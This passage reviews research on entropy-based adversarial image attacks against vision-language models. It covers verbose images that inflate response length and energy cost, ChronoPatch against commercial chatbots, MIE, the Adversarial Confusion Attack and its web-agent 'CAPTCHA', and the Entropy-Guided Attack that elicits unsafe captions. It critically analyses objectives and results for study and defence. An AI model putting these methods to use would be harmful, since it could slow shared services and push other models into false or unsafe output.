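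Ordinary attacks on text sometimes slow a network down. TextFooler reduced the efficacy of the patience-rule network on the sentiment task from 0.37 to 0.26, perhaps because it changed the prediction at some exits before others. Gu and colleagues also describe a study in which several ordinary text attacks slowed a multi-exit network. The study attributed slowdown to confidence that rises and falls from layer to layer. In these cases the slowdown is a by-product, and it is usually smaller than the slowdown from an attack designed to cause it.

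### Verbose images

A model generates text one token at a time until it produces an end-of-text token or reaches a length limit. Each token requires another pass through the model, so a longer answer takes more time and energy. Gao, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Inducing High Energy-Latency of Large Vision-Language Models with Verbose Images*, found that both increase roughly in proportion to the length of the output. Their attack alters an image so that a vision-language model writes a long description of it.

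The objective has three terms, which PGD minimises together:

- the average probability of the end-of-text token over all positions
- Σ KL(pₜ||uniform), where pₜ is the distribution at position t
- minus the nuclear norm of the model's hidden states, so that minimising the term makes the internal vectors for different tokens more varied

The second term is the entropy objective in another form, since KL(p||uniform) = log K − H(p). DeepSloth and SAME use the reverse divergence, KL(uniform||p). Gao and colleagues expected the second and third terms to help the first because each token depends on the ones before it, which makes it hard to delay the ending if the model still writes its usual caption.

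Raising entropy doesn't always make stopping less likely. At the end of a caption, where the end-of-text token is the most probable option, an entropy attack lowers its probability. In the middle of a sentence, the end-of-text token might have a probability of 0.001 and the entropy might be 2 nats. The attack then pushes down only tokens with a probability above exp(−2) ≈ 0.135, so it makes stopping more likely. The first term counteracts this.

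Gao and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 images from MS-COCO, a set of everyday photographs, with a budget of 8/255 and a limit of 512 tokens. The table shows the average output length and the share of mentioned objects that are not in the image.

| Model | Tokens, original | Tokens, verbose | Absent objects, original | Absent objects, verbose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 10 | 319 | 11% | 80% |
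| BLIP-2 | 9 | 227 | 12% | 52% |
| InstructBLIP | 64 | 140 | 24% | 56% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 45 | 321 | 19% | 47% |

Gao and colleagues report a 7.87-fold increase in length, calculated from the averages over the four models. The increases for individual models range from about 2-fold for InstructBLIP to 32-fold for BLIP. Random noise had almost no effect on length. Even with a budget of 2/255, the attack made BLIP-2's captions about ten times longer.

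The longer captions are also much less accurate. In three of the four models, more than half of the objects mentioned are absent from the image. This measure is a proportion, so a longer caption doesn't automatically score worse, but a model may have few real objects left to mention after its first sentences. The proportion also doesn't measure whether the text is coherent.

Gao and colleagues repeated the attack on BLIP-2 with every combination of terms to find out what each one contributes. The table gives the average number of tokens.

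| Terms in the objective | MS-COCO | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None (original images) | 9 | 8 |
| End-of-text | 119 | 148 |
| Uncertainty | 140 | 161 |
| Diversity | 104 | 129 |
| End-of-text and diversity | 151 | 152 |
| End-of-text and uncertainty | 178 | 218 |
| Uncertainty and diversity | 177 | 206 |
| All three | 227 | 251 |

Used alone, the uncertainty term is the most effective of the three, ahead of the term that directly targets the end-of-text token. Adding it to the other two makes captions 50% longer on MS-COCO and 65% longer on ImageNet. But each of the three terms alone makes captions more than ten times longer, so moving the model away from its usual short caption, regardless of how, may account for much of the effect.

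The ablation covers only one model, which generated its text by sampling. The uncertainty term might contribute less under greedy decoding, where a flatter distribution has no effect until another token becomes the most probable.

### Newer attacks

Verbose images rely on distributions recorded in a single pass through the model. *An Image Is Worth Ten Thousand Words* (2025) argues that this makes success hard to guarantee, because later distributions depend on the tokens the model actually generates.

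Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoPatch*, avoid this problem by optimising the length of the finished response. Their attack has no entropy term and could not easily have one, because the attacker sees only the text, not the probabilities. It tries small patches on the image, then keeps and recombines the ones that produce the longest responses. It then makes the patches fainter for as long as the response stays above a chosen length.

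Xing and colleagues compared ChronoPatch with verbose images on newer models, using greedy decoding and limiting both attacks to 5% of the image area. On MS-COCO, the increases in length were:

| Model | Verbose images | ChronoPatch |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 58% | 45% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84% | 133% |
| InternVL3-8B | 60% | 320% |

ChronoPatch did better than the verbose images attack on the two more recent models, although the latter had full access to the model's gradients. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of entropy, because the attacks also use different search methods and the verbose images attack normally alters the whole image. The percentages are also hard to compare with the earlier results, because Qwen3-VL already writes about 400 tokens for an unaltered image. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, no attack could have lengthened its responses by much more than 150%.

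Models attacked with ChronoPatch often produce repetitive text. Xing and colleagues found that the share of four-token sequences that repeat an earlier one rose from 8% to 66% for InternVL3 and from 0.4% to 30% for Qwen3-VL. A model that is repeating itself is often confident about the next token, so these long responses may have low entropy at many positions, although Xing and colleagues did not measure their entropy.

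They also attacked three commercial models with at most 500 queries each. Responses became 82% longer for ChatGPT-5, 42% longer for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 38% longer for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and took roughly twice as long to arrive.

Attackers still target uncertainty directly in systems that use confidence to decide how much computing to do. Gu and colleagues describe a refined attack on adaptive networks that jointly maximises energy use and minimises confidence, and it works even with only partial knowledge of the model. They also point to systems in which a small local model passes uncertain inputs to a larger one in the cloud. Lowering the local model's confidence adds work to a queue that other users share.

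## Raising entropy at every step of a generated text

Verbose images raise entropy throughout a caption to make it longer, and the longer captions are also less accurate. Other attacks raise entropy to make a text wrong or incoherent, whatever its length. These attacks have more opportunities to interfere with text generation than with a single classification, because the model chooses a new token at every position and each token becomes part of the input for the next choice.

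### How a change spreads through a text

If an attack has an independent 2% chance of flipping the top token at each position, a greedily decoded 60-token caption has a 70% chance of at least one flip. The model continues from the altered text, so a change from "cat" to "dog" in the first line can alter every sentence after it, while a change from "sofa" to "couch" near the end is harmless.

Under sampling, the attack doesn't need a flip. The entropy of a whole text is the sum of the entropies at its positions, each averaged over everything the model might have written before it:

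H(text) = H(p₁) + E[H(p₂)] + … + E[H(p_T)]

Raising the entropy at each of 60 positions by 0.1 nats adds 6 nats to the total. A distribution with entropy H is as spread out as a uniform distribution over exp(H) options, so the effective number of texts grows by a factor of about 400.

Teacher forcing measures entropy along one fixed text instead of averaging over the texts the model could generate. For example, suppose a model begins with "cat" (0.7) or "dog" (0.3). After "cat" it writes "sits" (0.9) or "sleeps" (0.1), and after "dog" it writes "runs" or "barks" with equal probability. The entropy of the two-word text is 0.611 + 0.7 × 0.325 + 0.3 × 0.693 = 1.046 nats. An attacker who feeds the model "cat sits" measures 0.611 + 0.325 = 0.936 nats and gets no gradient for what follows "dog".

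If the attack makes the model start with "dog", the next word depends on both "dog" and the altered image, because the model uses the image at every position. A change to the image therefore affects later tokens both directly and through the text already written. He, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these two effects in *High-Entropy Tokens as Multimodal Failure Points in Vision-Language Models*, a revised version of *Few Tokens Matter*. They attacked the fifth of positions where the model was most uncertain in captions from three open VLMs, and used an automatic judge to count unsafe outputs, such as violent or hateful descriptions.

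They then kept the text that each model had written for the attacked image, but replaced the image with the original or a white one, or removed it. Unsafe outputs became less frequent, but even with no image they were more common than for unaltered inputs. Keeping the attacked image and restoring the original text also reduced unsafe outputs, so the image and the text each seem to contribute to the effect.

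The same attack worked about equally well with both decoding methods. He and colleagues found that it lowered CIDEr, a score for how closely a caption matches reference captions, by 0.87 with greedy decoding and 0.85 with sampling. Under greedy decoding the text can change only through flips, so flips alone were enough to ruin the captions. Sampled captions may also start from a lower score, which would leave less room for a drop.

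### MIE

*Non-Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Vision-Language Models via Maximizing Information Entropy* (Liu et al., 2024) describes MIE as a white-box attack, based on PGD, that aims to degrade a model's overall understanding of an image. The attack maximises entropy in the output logits, the attention and the hidden states at every position of the generated description.

The output entropy is the H(p) of the earlier sections, computed for the next token.

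Attention entropy measures how widely the model spreads its attention over the input. At each layer, the model combines information from image patches and earlier tokens, using weights that are never negative and sum to 1. Suppose the model is about to name a spoon, and gives a weight of 0.85 to the patch that shows it and 0.05 to each of three others. The entropy of these weights is 0.588 nats. It would reach its maximum of log 4 = 1.386 nats if all four patches, including the one that shows the spoon, had a weight of 0.25.

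Hidden states are the vectors that pass from one layer to the next. Their entries can be negative and need not sum to 1, so an attacker first has to convert them into a distribution, for example with a softmax. High entropy within a vector then means that no entry is much larger than the others. The diversity term in verbose images instead aims to make the vectors for different tokens less alike.

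A model's output can be confident even when its internal entropy is high. For example, a model could spread its attention evenly over a photograph of a clear sky and still assign nearly all the probability to the word "sky". The internal terms could help at positions where the model is very confident, because gradients through the output softmax vanish there and the internal terms' gradients don't pass through it.

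In an earlier version of the paper by He and colleagues, MIE made 94 to 95% of captions wrong on each of three models, and so did an attack that raised only the output entropy at all positions. This comparison is limited evidence of how much the internal terms add, because so few captions stayed correct that it could hardly have shown an advantage for either attack.

### The Adversarial Confusion Attack

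Hoscilowicz and Janicki presented the published version of their attack at ESANN, a conference on neural networks, in April 2026. It raises entropy at a single position, the last one in the prompt, where the model predicts the first token of its answer. The attacker maximises the average over several models:

(1/J) Σⱼ H(pⱼ)

Here J is the number of models and pⱼ is the first-token distribution of model j. The prompt doesn't change during the attack, so the attacker measures the exact distribution from which the model will choose its first token. The attack needs no reference caption, so it can easily combine models that would describe the image differently.

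The drawback is that the objective covers only the first token of a description. That token is often an ordinary word such as "The", "This" or "A", and uncertainty among these would be harmless by itself. Most of the false descriptions that Hoscilowicz and Janicki print begin with such words. The false content must come from later tokens, so the altered image presumably disturbs more of the model's processing than the objective measures.

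The main experiments used a screenshot of the BBC homepage, reduced to 448 × 448 pixels, and four open models (Qwen3-VL-2B, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, LLaVA-1.6-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B). The search ran for 50 steps and kept the image with the highest average entropy. In the formula for each step, the attack multiplies the gradient by a learning rate instead of using only its sign, so the gradient's size affects how much the image changes.

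### Why the attack uses only the top 50 tokens

Using only 50 logits makes models with different vocabularies comparable, but the number kept also affects the search. Hoscilowicz and Janicki report that keeping only five made the images transfer less well, while using the whole vocabulary made the optimisation unstable. They don't explain either result, but the entropy formula suggests a reason. In the table, the top token always has a probability of 0.9 and the remaining tokens share 0.1 equally.

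| Tokens included | Entropy | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.464 | 1.609 |
| 50 | 0.714 | 3.912 |
| 50,000 | 1.407 | 10.820 |

With a vocabulary of 50,000, the attack can raise the entropy from 0.464 to 1.407 by moving probability from four plausible alternatives to thousands of irrelevant tokens, without weakening the top token. An objective that can rise in so many ways might well be harder to optimise. With only five tokens, the attack can raise entropy by evening out the probabilities of a few words that one model favours, but another model may favour different ones.

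### Entropy ratios

Hoscilowicz and Janicki measure the effect with what they call the effective confusion ratio. This is the entropy for the attacked image divided by a baseline, which is the entropy for the original image or for an image with random noise of the same size, whichever is higher. A ratio of 1 means that the attacked image produced no more entropy than the baseline. The table gives the average ratio over the four models for each learning rate.

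| Attack | Rate 0.5 | Rate 0.05 | Rate 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full image, ε = 1.0 | 3.27 | 4.84 | 5.08 |
| Full image, ε = 0.01 | 1.24 | 1.93 | 2.30 |
| Full image on an unseen model, ε = 1.0 | 1.65 | 1.38 | 1.14 |
| Full image on an unseen model, ε = 0.01 | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.10 |

These ratios are hard to interpret without the baselines. The paper describes them only as low, with an entropy below 0.6 nats for the original image. If the baseline were 0.5 nats, a ratio of 5.08 would correspond to 2.54 nats, or 65% of the maximum for 50 tokens. Even then, a single token could have a probability of just over 50%.

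The uncertainty is greater for the invisible changes at ε = 0.01. With a baseline of 0.3 nats, a ratio of 2.30 would give 0.69 nats. This is the entropy of an even tie between two tokens, but it is also close to the entropy in the second row of the previous table, where one token has a probability of 90%. Hoscilowicz and Janicki take the higher ratios as evidence that invisible changes can destabilise the text, but they do not count how many of the open models' descriptions became wrong at this budget.

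The transfer tests used two models from one family, Qwen or LLaVA, to build each image and a model from the other family to test it. With an unlimited budget, ranking the learning rates by entropy gives opposite orders for the models used to build the image and for unseen models. The smallest rate produced the highest entropy on the known models (5.08) but had little effect on unseen ones (1.14). Small steps may have fitted the image too closely to the known models, although the transfer images were also built using fewer models. At ε = 0.01, entropy on unseen models rose by only about 10%.

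### Tests on commercial models

Hoscilowicz and Janicki also gave the images to seven commercial models through LMSYS Arena, a website for comparing models, with the prompt "Describe this image." They counted an attack as successful if the description was clearly unrelated to the image. The table shows the results with an unlimited budget.

| Learning rate | Coherent false description | Refusal | No effect |
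|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | none | all seven |
| 0.05 | GPT-5.1, GPT-o3, GPT-4o, Nova Pro | Grok 4 | Gemini 2.5, Gemini 3.0 |
| 0.01 | GPT-5.1, GPT-4o | Grok 4 | GPT-o3, Gemini 2.5, Gemini 3.0, Nova Pro |

The attack produced a false description in six of the 21 cases. The images made with ε = 0.01 failed on every model, and the models described the original website accurately. The images made with a learning rate of 0.5 had transferred best to unseen open models but fooled none of the commercial ones. A higher entropy ratio on an open model therefore did not predict success in this test.

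The false descriptions could be detailed. In an earlier preprint, Hoscilowicz and Janicki show GPT-4o describing a vending machine, GPT-5 a map of central Europe, and GPT-o3 a subway car in one test and a cash machine in another. They do not report what the commercial models wrote when given ordinary random noise, so some of these false descriptions may be a response to noise in general.

This is a small, qualitative test, with one outcome for each model and setting. The results may not hold for the newer models that have since replaced the ones tested.

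### Five kinds of failure

Hoscilowicz and Janicki sort the faulty descriptions into five kinds:

| Kind | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Blindness | claims that it cannot see or process the image |
| Subtle | recognises the general subject but gives wrong or uninformative details |
| Language switch | changes to a non-English script without being asked |
| Delusional | confidently describes objects that are not there |
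| Collapse | loses all coherence and repeats itself |

All five kinds of failure occurred in attacks on the full image with access to the models. Collapse typically went with the highest entropy, while subtle and delusional failures went with smaller increases. The commercial models mainly produced delusional descriptions and language switches, with no collapse or blindness. The paper gives no counts, so readers can't tell how strong these associations are.

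The attack raises and measures entropy only before the first token. This may explain why high entropy is linked to collapse, even though a model that repeats itself often assigns high probability to its next token. Entropy could start high, then fall with each repetition once the model enters a loop. After a smaller disturbance, the model may still write fluently, and each false detail then makes related ones more likely. If so, the attacks that raise entropy most are poorly suited to producing a believable false description.

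### A possible defence against web agents

Hoscilowicz and Janicki propose using a patch of visible noise to keep AI agents off a website. They call it an adversarial CAPTCHA, after the tests that websites use to tell people from programs. The patch can be visible because its purpose is to stop the agent from working.

A patch of 128 × 128 pixels in the middle of the screenshot, about 8% of its area, gave an average entropy ratio of 1.94 at the best learning rate, compared with 5.08 for the full image. The descriptions mostly showed blindness or subtle errors, largely regardless of how much the entropy rose.

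The preprint reports a higher ratio of 3.05 for a patch covering about 9% of a larger screenshot from a different website. In its examples, Qwen2.5-VL answered that it could not see any image, and LLaVA-1.5 described a person with a necklace. Qwen3-VL refused to help, which fits none of the five kinds but would also stop an agent.

A website owner usually won't know which model a visiting agent uses, so the patch would have to work on unseen models. Hoscilowicz and Janicki tested patches only on the models they had used to make them. Their attacks that transferred to commercial models altered the full image with no limit on the size of the changes, which would make a page unreadable to human visitors.

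The tests also involved describing an image, whereas an agent has to complete a task over several steps. Hoscilowicz and Janicki leave such tasks to future work, along with making the patches survive compression, rendering and small geometric changes. They also suggest hiding the perturbation in a site's background textures or colour scheme. These perturbations would not affect an agent that reads the page's HTML instead of a screenshot.

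## Raising entropy only where the model is already uncertain

MIE raises entropy at every position of a caption, and the Adversarial Confusion Attack raises it at only one. The Entropy-Guided Attack (EGA) by He and colleagues concentrates on the 20% of positions where the model was most uncertain before the attack. They argue that these positions determine how the text continues, so disturbing them is enough to ruin it.

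### Forks in a reasoning text

The idea comes from research on training language models to reason. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, had Qwen3-8B answer questions from AIME, a mathematics competition, and measured the entropy at more than a million positions. Just over half had an entropy below 0.01 nats, so the top token had a probability above 99.8%. Only a fifth had an entropy above 0.672 nats.

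At the most uncertain positions, the model tended to write words that connect steps of an argument, such as "however", "because" and "suppose". At the most certain ones, it was usually finishing a word, a piece of code or a mathematical expression. Wang and colleagues call the uncertain positions forks, because the model could continue in several directions.

They tested this by changing the sampling temperature, which divides the logits before the softmax, so higher values flatten the distribution. Lowering the temperature at the forks hurt the model's scores much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it elsewhere could make the model write nonsense, and gave much worse scores than raising it at the forks.

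This evidence complicates the case for attacking the forks. They clearly matter, but moderately increasing their entropy improved the model's reasoning, and the nonsense came from extra uncertainty at the other positions. The reason may be that temperature affects sampling more where the model is confident. Doubling the temperature at a position with probabilities of (0.97, 0.02, 0.01) raises the chance of sampling something other than the top token from 3% to 20%. At (0.45, 0.40, 0.15), the chance rises only from 55% to 60%. Unlike temperature, however, an altered image can change which token ranks first.

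Wang and colleagues also trained models with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers, updating them on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. Qwen3-8B did about as well as when trained on all tokens, and the larger Qwen3-32B did better, by 7.71 points on the 2024 questions and 11.04 on the 2025 questions. Training on the other 80% gave much worse results. These experiments were about which tokens a model learns from, and involved no images or attacker.

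### Entropy and the distance to a tie

Uncertain positions are often easier to flip. The KL divergence from a distribution to its nearest tie, derived earlier for the cat photograph, measures how far the model's output has to move. The table compares four positions.

| Token probabilities | Entropy | Lead of the top token in logits | KL distance to the nearest tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.15 | 3.88 | 0.59 |
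| 0.45, 0.40, 0.15 | 1.01 | 0.12 | 0.0015 |
| 0.51, 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.04 | 0.0002 |
| 0.5, and 0.01 for each of 50 others | 2.65 | 3.91 | 0.30 |

The first position is about 400 times as far from a tie as the second, which fits the claim. The last position has the highest entropy of the four, but its runner-up is as far behind in logits as in the first row. An attacker who ranks positions by entropy would choose it first, although it is the second hardest to flip by KL distance and the hardest by logits. (It does have 50 possible challengers, so the attacker has more ways to succeed.)

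Entropy is more reliable for ruling out near-ties than for finding them. A tie for first place requires at least 0.693 nats, so any position below Wang and colleagues' threshold of 0.672 is at least 0.02 nats short of a tie, and its top token has a probability of at least 60%. A position below 0.01 nats is at least 0.68 nats short. High entropy, however, does not guarantee that a position is close to a tie. Ranking positions by the gap between the top two tokens would avoid this problem, but He and colleagues rank them by entropy.

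A flip at a near-tie may also be harmless, because the tied tokens may mean the same thing. Suppose the three tokens in the second row are "couch", "sofa" and "bench". If "couch" and "sofa" count as one option, the probabilities are 0.85 and 0.15, and the distance to a tie rises from 0.0015 to 0.27 nats. Many near-ties in a caption could be between synonyms.

The entropy objective is not ideal at near-ties either, because it lowers both leading tokens, as it did with cat and dog.

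Finally, a position can be uncertain for reasons unrelated to the image, such as a choice between a comma and "and". Changing pixels may have little effect there, even when entropy is high. Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case in *Corrupted but Correct*, where they tried to make Qwen2.5-VL-7B caption 200 photographs as "A coconut." After "A", "coconut" ranked 3,488th of 152,064 tokens for every photograph, with or without the attack. They conclude that the image could not change the model's prediction at this position.

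The paper's figures are inconsistent, though. A token ranked 3,488th has a probability of at most 1/3,488, so its cross-entropy is at least 8.2 nats, and the average over the three target tokens is at least 2.7. Yet the paper reports that the attack reduced this average to nearly zero. The rank was also identical for 200 different photographs, which could mean that the measurement did not depend on the image. The result needs checking before anyone relies on it.

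### How the Entropy-Guided Attack works

The attacker first uses teacher forcing to measure the entropy at each position of the clean caption. The set S contains the 20% of positions with the highest entropy, for example 12 positions in a caption of 60 tokens. The attack maximises their mean entropy:

L = (1/|S|) Σ H(pₜ), summed over the positions t in S

The attack runs for 300 steps and recomputes S every 50 steps, because the caption changes along with the image.

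The full version of EGA adds a word bank to the entropy ranking used in the basic version. To build the bank, He et al. attacked a source model and listed the 100 tokens that most often stopped being the model's top prediction. The attacker adds to S every position where the clean caption contains one of these tokens, so the full version can target more than 20% of the caption.

The pixel limit is 8/255 with or without selection, although He et al. describe selective attacks as using less of the budget. Selection changes the gradient, which is computed from 12 positions instead of 60.

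Averaging entropy over the whole caption already favors uncertain positions somewhat. The entropy weight on the top logit never exceeds the entropy, so it is below 0.01 at any position with an entropy below 0.01 nats. For the cat photograph, the weight was 0.312. If captions resemble the reasoning texts that Wang and colleagues measured, about half the positions contribute almost nothing to the gradient, so leaving them out should make little difference.

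### Results on captions and questions

He and colleagues tested three open VLMs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL3.5-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B, on 1,000 photographs from MS-COCO. They compared EGA with ordinary PGD, MIE and two attacks designed for VLMs. Of these two, VLA adds momentum and varies the input during the search, and COA attacks the model's representation of the image. A language model judged whether each caption had become wrong compared with the clean one, and whether its content was harmful. The table gives the range across the three models, as reported in the first version of the paper.

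| Attack | Captions made wrong | Drop in CIDEr | Harmful captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 89–91% | 0.79–0.84 | 1–2% |
| VLA | 88–89% | 0.78–0.80 | 0–1% |
| COA | 94–95% | 0.88–0.93 | 0–2% |
| MIE | 94–95% | 0.89–0.91 | 14–23% |
| EGA | 93–95% | 0.85–0.88 | 37–47% |

All five attacks made nearly every caption wrong, so their success rates give little indication of which is strongest. EGA did not cause the largest drop in CIDEr on any of the three models. MIE did on Qwen, and COA, which does not use entropy, did on the other two.

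The attacks differ much more in the share of harmful captions, which are unsafe descriptions, usually of photographs that show nothing unsafe. In the third version of the paper, from May 2026, the shares are lower, at 30 to 39% for EGA and 11 to 19% for MIE.

A second test used 1,000 questions about text in photographs, taken from the TextVQA dataset. The implied accuracy before the attacks was 84% for Qwen, 85% for InternVL and 58% for LLaVA. The next table shows the accuracy after the attacks, as reported in the first version of the paper.

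| Attack | Accuracy of Qwen, InternVL, LLaVA | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 17%, 17%, 13% | 0–2% |
| VLA | 16%, 15%, 18% | 0–2% |
| COA | 7%, 8%, 2% | 0–1% |
| MIE | 4%, 3%, 9% | 12–13% |
| EGA | 5%, 4%, 11% | 23–29% |

The pattern is the same as for captions. MIE reduced accuracy slightly more than EGA on all three models, but EGA produced about twice as many harmful answers, even though answers to these questions are short. The PGD result for Qwen is doubtful, because the paper's accuracy and success rate together imply an original accuracy above 100%.

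### Whether the choice of positions matters

He and colleagues varied the share of caption positions they attacked, from a small fraction to all of them. They report that attacking 20% of positions lowered CIDEr the most on all three models, more than attacking 100%. Their comparison of selective and full attacks, again from the first version, does not support this claim.

| Attack | Qwen: CIDEr drop, harmful | InternVL: CIDEr drop, harmful | LLaVA: CIDEr drop, harmful |
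|---|---|---|---|
| EGA, selected positions | 0.883, 43% | 0.862, 37% | 0.846, 47% |
| EGA, all positions | 0.894, 36% | 0.885, 29% | 0.853, 40% |
| MIE, top 20% | 0.885, 40% | 0.903, 28% | 0.891, 51% |
| MIE, all positions | 0.892, 14% | 0.905, 23% | 0.893, 21% |

In all six comparisons, attacking every position damaged the captions slightly more than attacking only the uncertain ones. Such small differences are expected from the entropy gradient. But attacking only the uncertain positions raised the share of harmful captions in all six, by 7 to 8 percentage points for EGA and by 5 to 30 for MIE.

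The size of that effect is uncertain because two of the paper's results conflict. In the first experiment, attacking Qwen's whole caption raised the share of harmful captions only 5 percentage points above the share for clean images. In the comparison of selective and full attacks, the share for Qwen was 36%, or 30% in the third version. The word bank cannot explain the difference, because it adds no positions when the attack already includes them all. The figures would be consistent if about 25% of the clean captions were harmful, but that is implausible when ordinary PGD produced about 1%.

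When the attack targeted one tenth of the positions at a time, the difference between uncertain and certain positions was more gradual. In the first version, attacking the most uncertain tenth produced harmful captions in about 26% of cases for Qwen, 35% for InternVL and 36% for LLaVA. Positions in the middle of the ranking gave 20 to 25%, and the most certain positions mostly gave 10 to 20%, although LLaVA had a second peak near the bottom. Uncertain positions were the best targets, but raising entropy almost anywhere produced far more harmful captions than an ordinary attack.

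Entropy was also not the best way to choose positions. The next table compares the basic attack with one that uses only the word bank and one that uses both, as reported in the first version.

| Positions under attack | CIDEr drop | Harmful captions |
|---|---|---|
| Highest entropy | 0.807 | 30.5% |
| Words in the bank | 0.843 | 32.8% |
| Both | 0.860 | 38.3% |

The bank records which tokens flipped under attack, so it reflects uncertainty, the effect of the image, and the gap between the top tokens. That may be why it did better. But He and colleagues do not match the number of positions in the comparison, so the bank may have done better only because it selects more of them.

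The bank's flips also may not change the meaning. On Qwen, the bank's 15 most vulnerable tokens stopped being the top prediction in 75 to 96% of cases, and the corresponding tokens flipped at least 70% of the time on the other two models. These rates include any change of the top token, so a switch between synonyms counts as much as a switch to a false object.

Other details of the attack had larger effects on the captions than the choice between 20% and 100% of positions. These figures come from the third version:

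| Change to the attack | CIDEr drop | Harmful captions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 0.869 | 34.6% |
| Signed PGD steps instead of Adam | 0.833 | 31.2% |
| 100 steps instead of 300 | 0.622 | 23.3% |
| Positions recomputed at every step | 0.878 | 35.1% |
| Positions never recomputed | 0.642 | 22.6% |

Recomputing the positions at every step took 1,657 seconds, compared with 285 seconds when they were recomputed every 50 steps, and hardly improved the result. Never recomputing them made the attack much weaker. However, each update also replaces the fixed text used for teacher forcing with the model's new caption. The attack may gain mainly from following the new caption, which would also help an attack on every position, so the result does not establish that choosing the right positions matters.

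### How far to trust the harmful share

For the basic selective attack, the reported share of harmful captions fell from 35–49% in the paper's first version to 20–31% in its third. The main reason appears to be a change of judge. The first version used GPT-4o to classify captions, while the third used GPT-5 and also showed it the image. In both versions, a list of explicit patterns flagged the most obvious cases first.

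One experiment makes this explanation more likely. In the tests of word bank size, the CIDEr drops in the two versions are identical to four decimal places, so the captions were probably the same. But the harmful share for a bank of 100 words fell from 38.3% to 34.6%.

The judge's instructions also make the category broad. The judge must mark an ambiguous caption as unsafe if it is plausibly harmful, and the possible topics include alcohol, tobacco and political persuasion. A false description of a party or an election rally could therefore be marked unsafe.

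He and colleagues checked the newer judge against 400 labels from 20 people, who did not know which attack or model had produced each caption. The judge agreed with the majority label 83.6% of the time. It flagged 65.5% of the captions that people considered unsafe, and people agreed with 74.5% of its flags.

These figures imply that people marked about 29% of the captions as unsafe and the judge about 25%. Two raters who assigned labels at random at those rates would agree about 60% of the time. Cohen's κ corrects for this by measuring how much of the distance between chance and perfect agreement the judge covers:

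κ = (0.836 − 0.605) / (1 − 0.605) ≈ 0.58

The paper reports 0.584. Agreement between people was only slightly higher, at 83.5% (κ = 0.615), so much of the disagreement comes from the task itself.

He et al. call their harmful shares conservative because the judge missed more unsafe captions than it wrongly flagged, but whether the shares are conservative depends on how common unsafe captions are. The same figures imply that the judge flagged about 9% of the captions people considered safe. If these error rates applied to every attack, an attack that made 5% of captions unsafe would get a reported share of about 12%. Part of MIE's reported share of 11 to 19% could therefore be false alarms. Correcting for such errors would widen the gap between MIE and EGA, so the errors are unlikely to explain the gap.

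It is less clear why entropy attacks lead to unsafe themes. He et al. found that the total probability of a list of words linked to such themes rose at the attacked positions and at several positions after them. But raising entropy moves probability from likely tokens to unlikely ones, and a word such as "weapon" is unlikely in a caption of a kitchen. If the combined probability of all unlikely tokens rose from 10% to 40%, and each token's probability grew by the same factor, the total for any list of them would quadruple, whether it contained weapons or musical instruments. A comparison with unlikely but harmless words would show whether the attack favours unsafe themes.

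### Transfer to other models

He and colleagues expected the attack to transfer because different models are uncertain before similar words. They made images against each of the three models and tested them on the other two. For comparison, they included XTA, an attack by Huang and colleagues designed to transfer between models. The first version gives these ranges for unseen models:

| Attack | Drop in CIDEr | Harmful captions |
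|---|---|---|
| XTA | 0.73–0.81 | under 1% |
| MIE | 0.23–0.32 | 10–13% |
| EGA | 0.33–0.42 | 17–26% |

XTA degraded the captions about twice as much as EGA did, so targeting uncertain positions is a poor choice for an attacker who only wants wrong captions from an unseen model. EGA transferred better than MIE and produced the highest share of harmful captions, although that share was only 10 to 16% in the third version.

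Images transferred better to larger models of the same family. The harmful share was 20% on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, 24% on InternVL3.5-8B and 24% on LLaVA-1.5-13B, with CIDEr drops of 0.41 to 0.46. He and colleagues attribute this to models in the same family having the same or very similar image encoders. If so, the transfer may depend more on how the models process an image than on where they are uncertain in a sentence.

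An attack on the encoder alone can ruin captions. The attack in *VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does not use the language model or compute any token probabilities. It changes the pixels so that the encoder's vectors for the image patches point in directions as different as possible from the original ones. Mei and colleagues report that, with budgets of 2/255 and 4/255, smaller than in EGA's tests, the attack reduced captioning performance by as much as 94.5% and performance on questions by 75.7%.

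They also prove that if a linear layer connects the encoder to the language model, part of the change must reach the language model. When the patch vectors move by a total distance Δ, the language model's inputs move by at least σΔ, where σ is the smallest factor by which the layer can stretch a vector. This guarantee requires σ to be greater than zero, and it doesn't extend to the text the model generates.

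The language model may still undo such a change. Arokiaraj and colleagues followed the rank of "coconut" through the layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. At the input to the language model, the attack raised the word by 5,724 places for photographs where the attack succeeded and by 3,619 places for those where it failed. By the last layer, the word was still 3,754 places higher than without the attack where the attack succeeded, but 1,580 places lower where it failed. These are correlations from one model and one target, and they do not show which part of the model caused the difference.

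### Selecting positions to train a model

In *Boosting RL-Based Visual Reasoning with Selective Adversarial Entropy Intervention*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) use the same kind of attack to train VLMs, but avoid the positions that EGA targets. They combine it with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes a group of answers to each question and training favours those that score above the group's average. Varied answers are useful because, if all the answers receive the same score, there is no better one to favour.

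Yu and colleagues create variety by making half the answers from an altered image. They take one signed-gradient step that raises the entropy of the model's earlier answers. For a small step of size ε, the increase is approximately

ε × Σ |∂H/∂xᵢ|

where the sum runs over all the colour values xᵢ. The step is 2/255 or 3/255, depending on the dataset, so the image stays close to the original and the question remains answerable.

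The objective leaves out the positions with the lowest and highest entropy. Like He and colleagues, Yu and colleagues cite the finding that uncertain positions determine the course of a reasoning text. They conclude that raising entropy at these positions could make a correct answer wrong and would add little variety, since the model already spreads probability over several options there. In answers that turn out wrong, a disturbance at an uncertain position could help by changing the course of the reasoning. But the method has no information about which answers are correct when it alters the image, so it leaves out both groups of positions in every answer.

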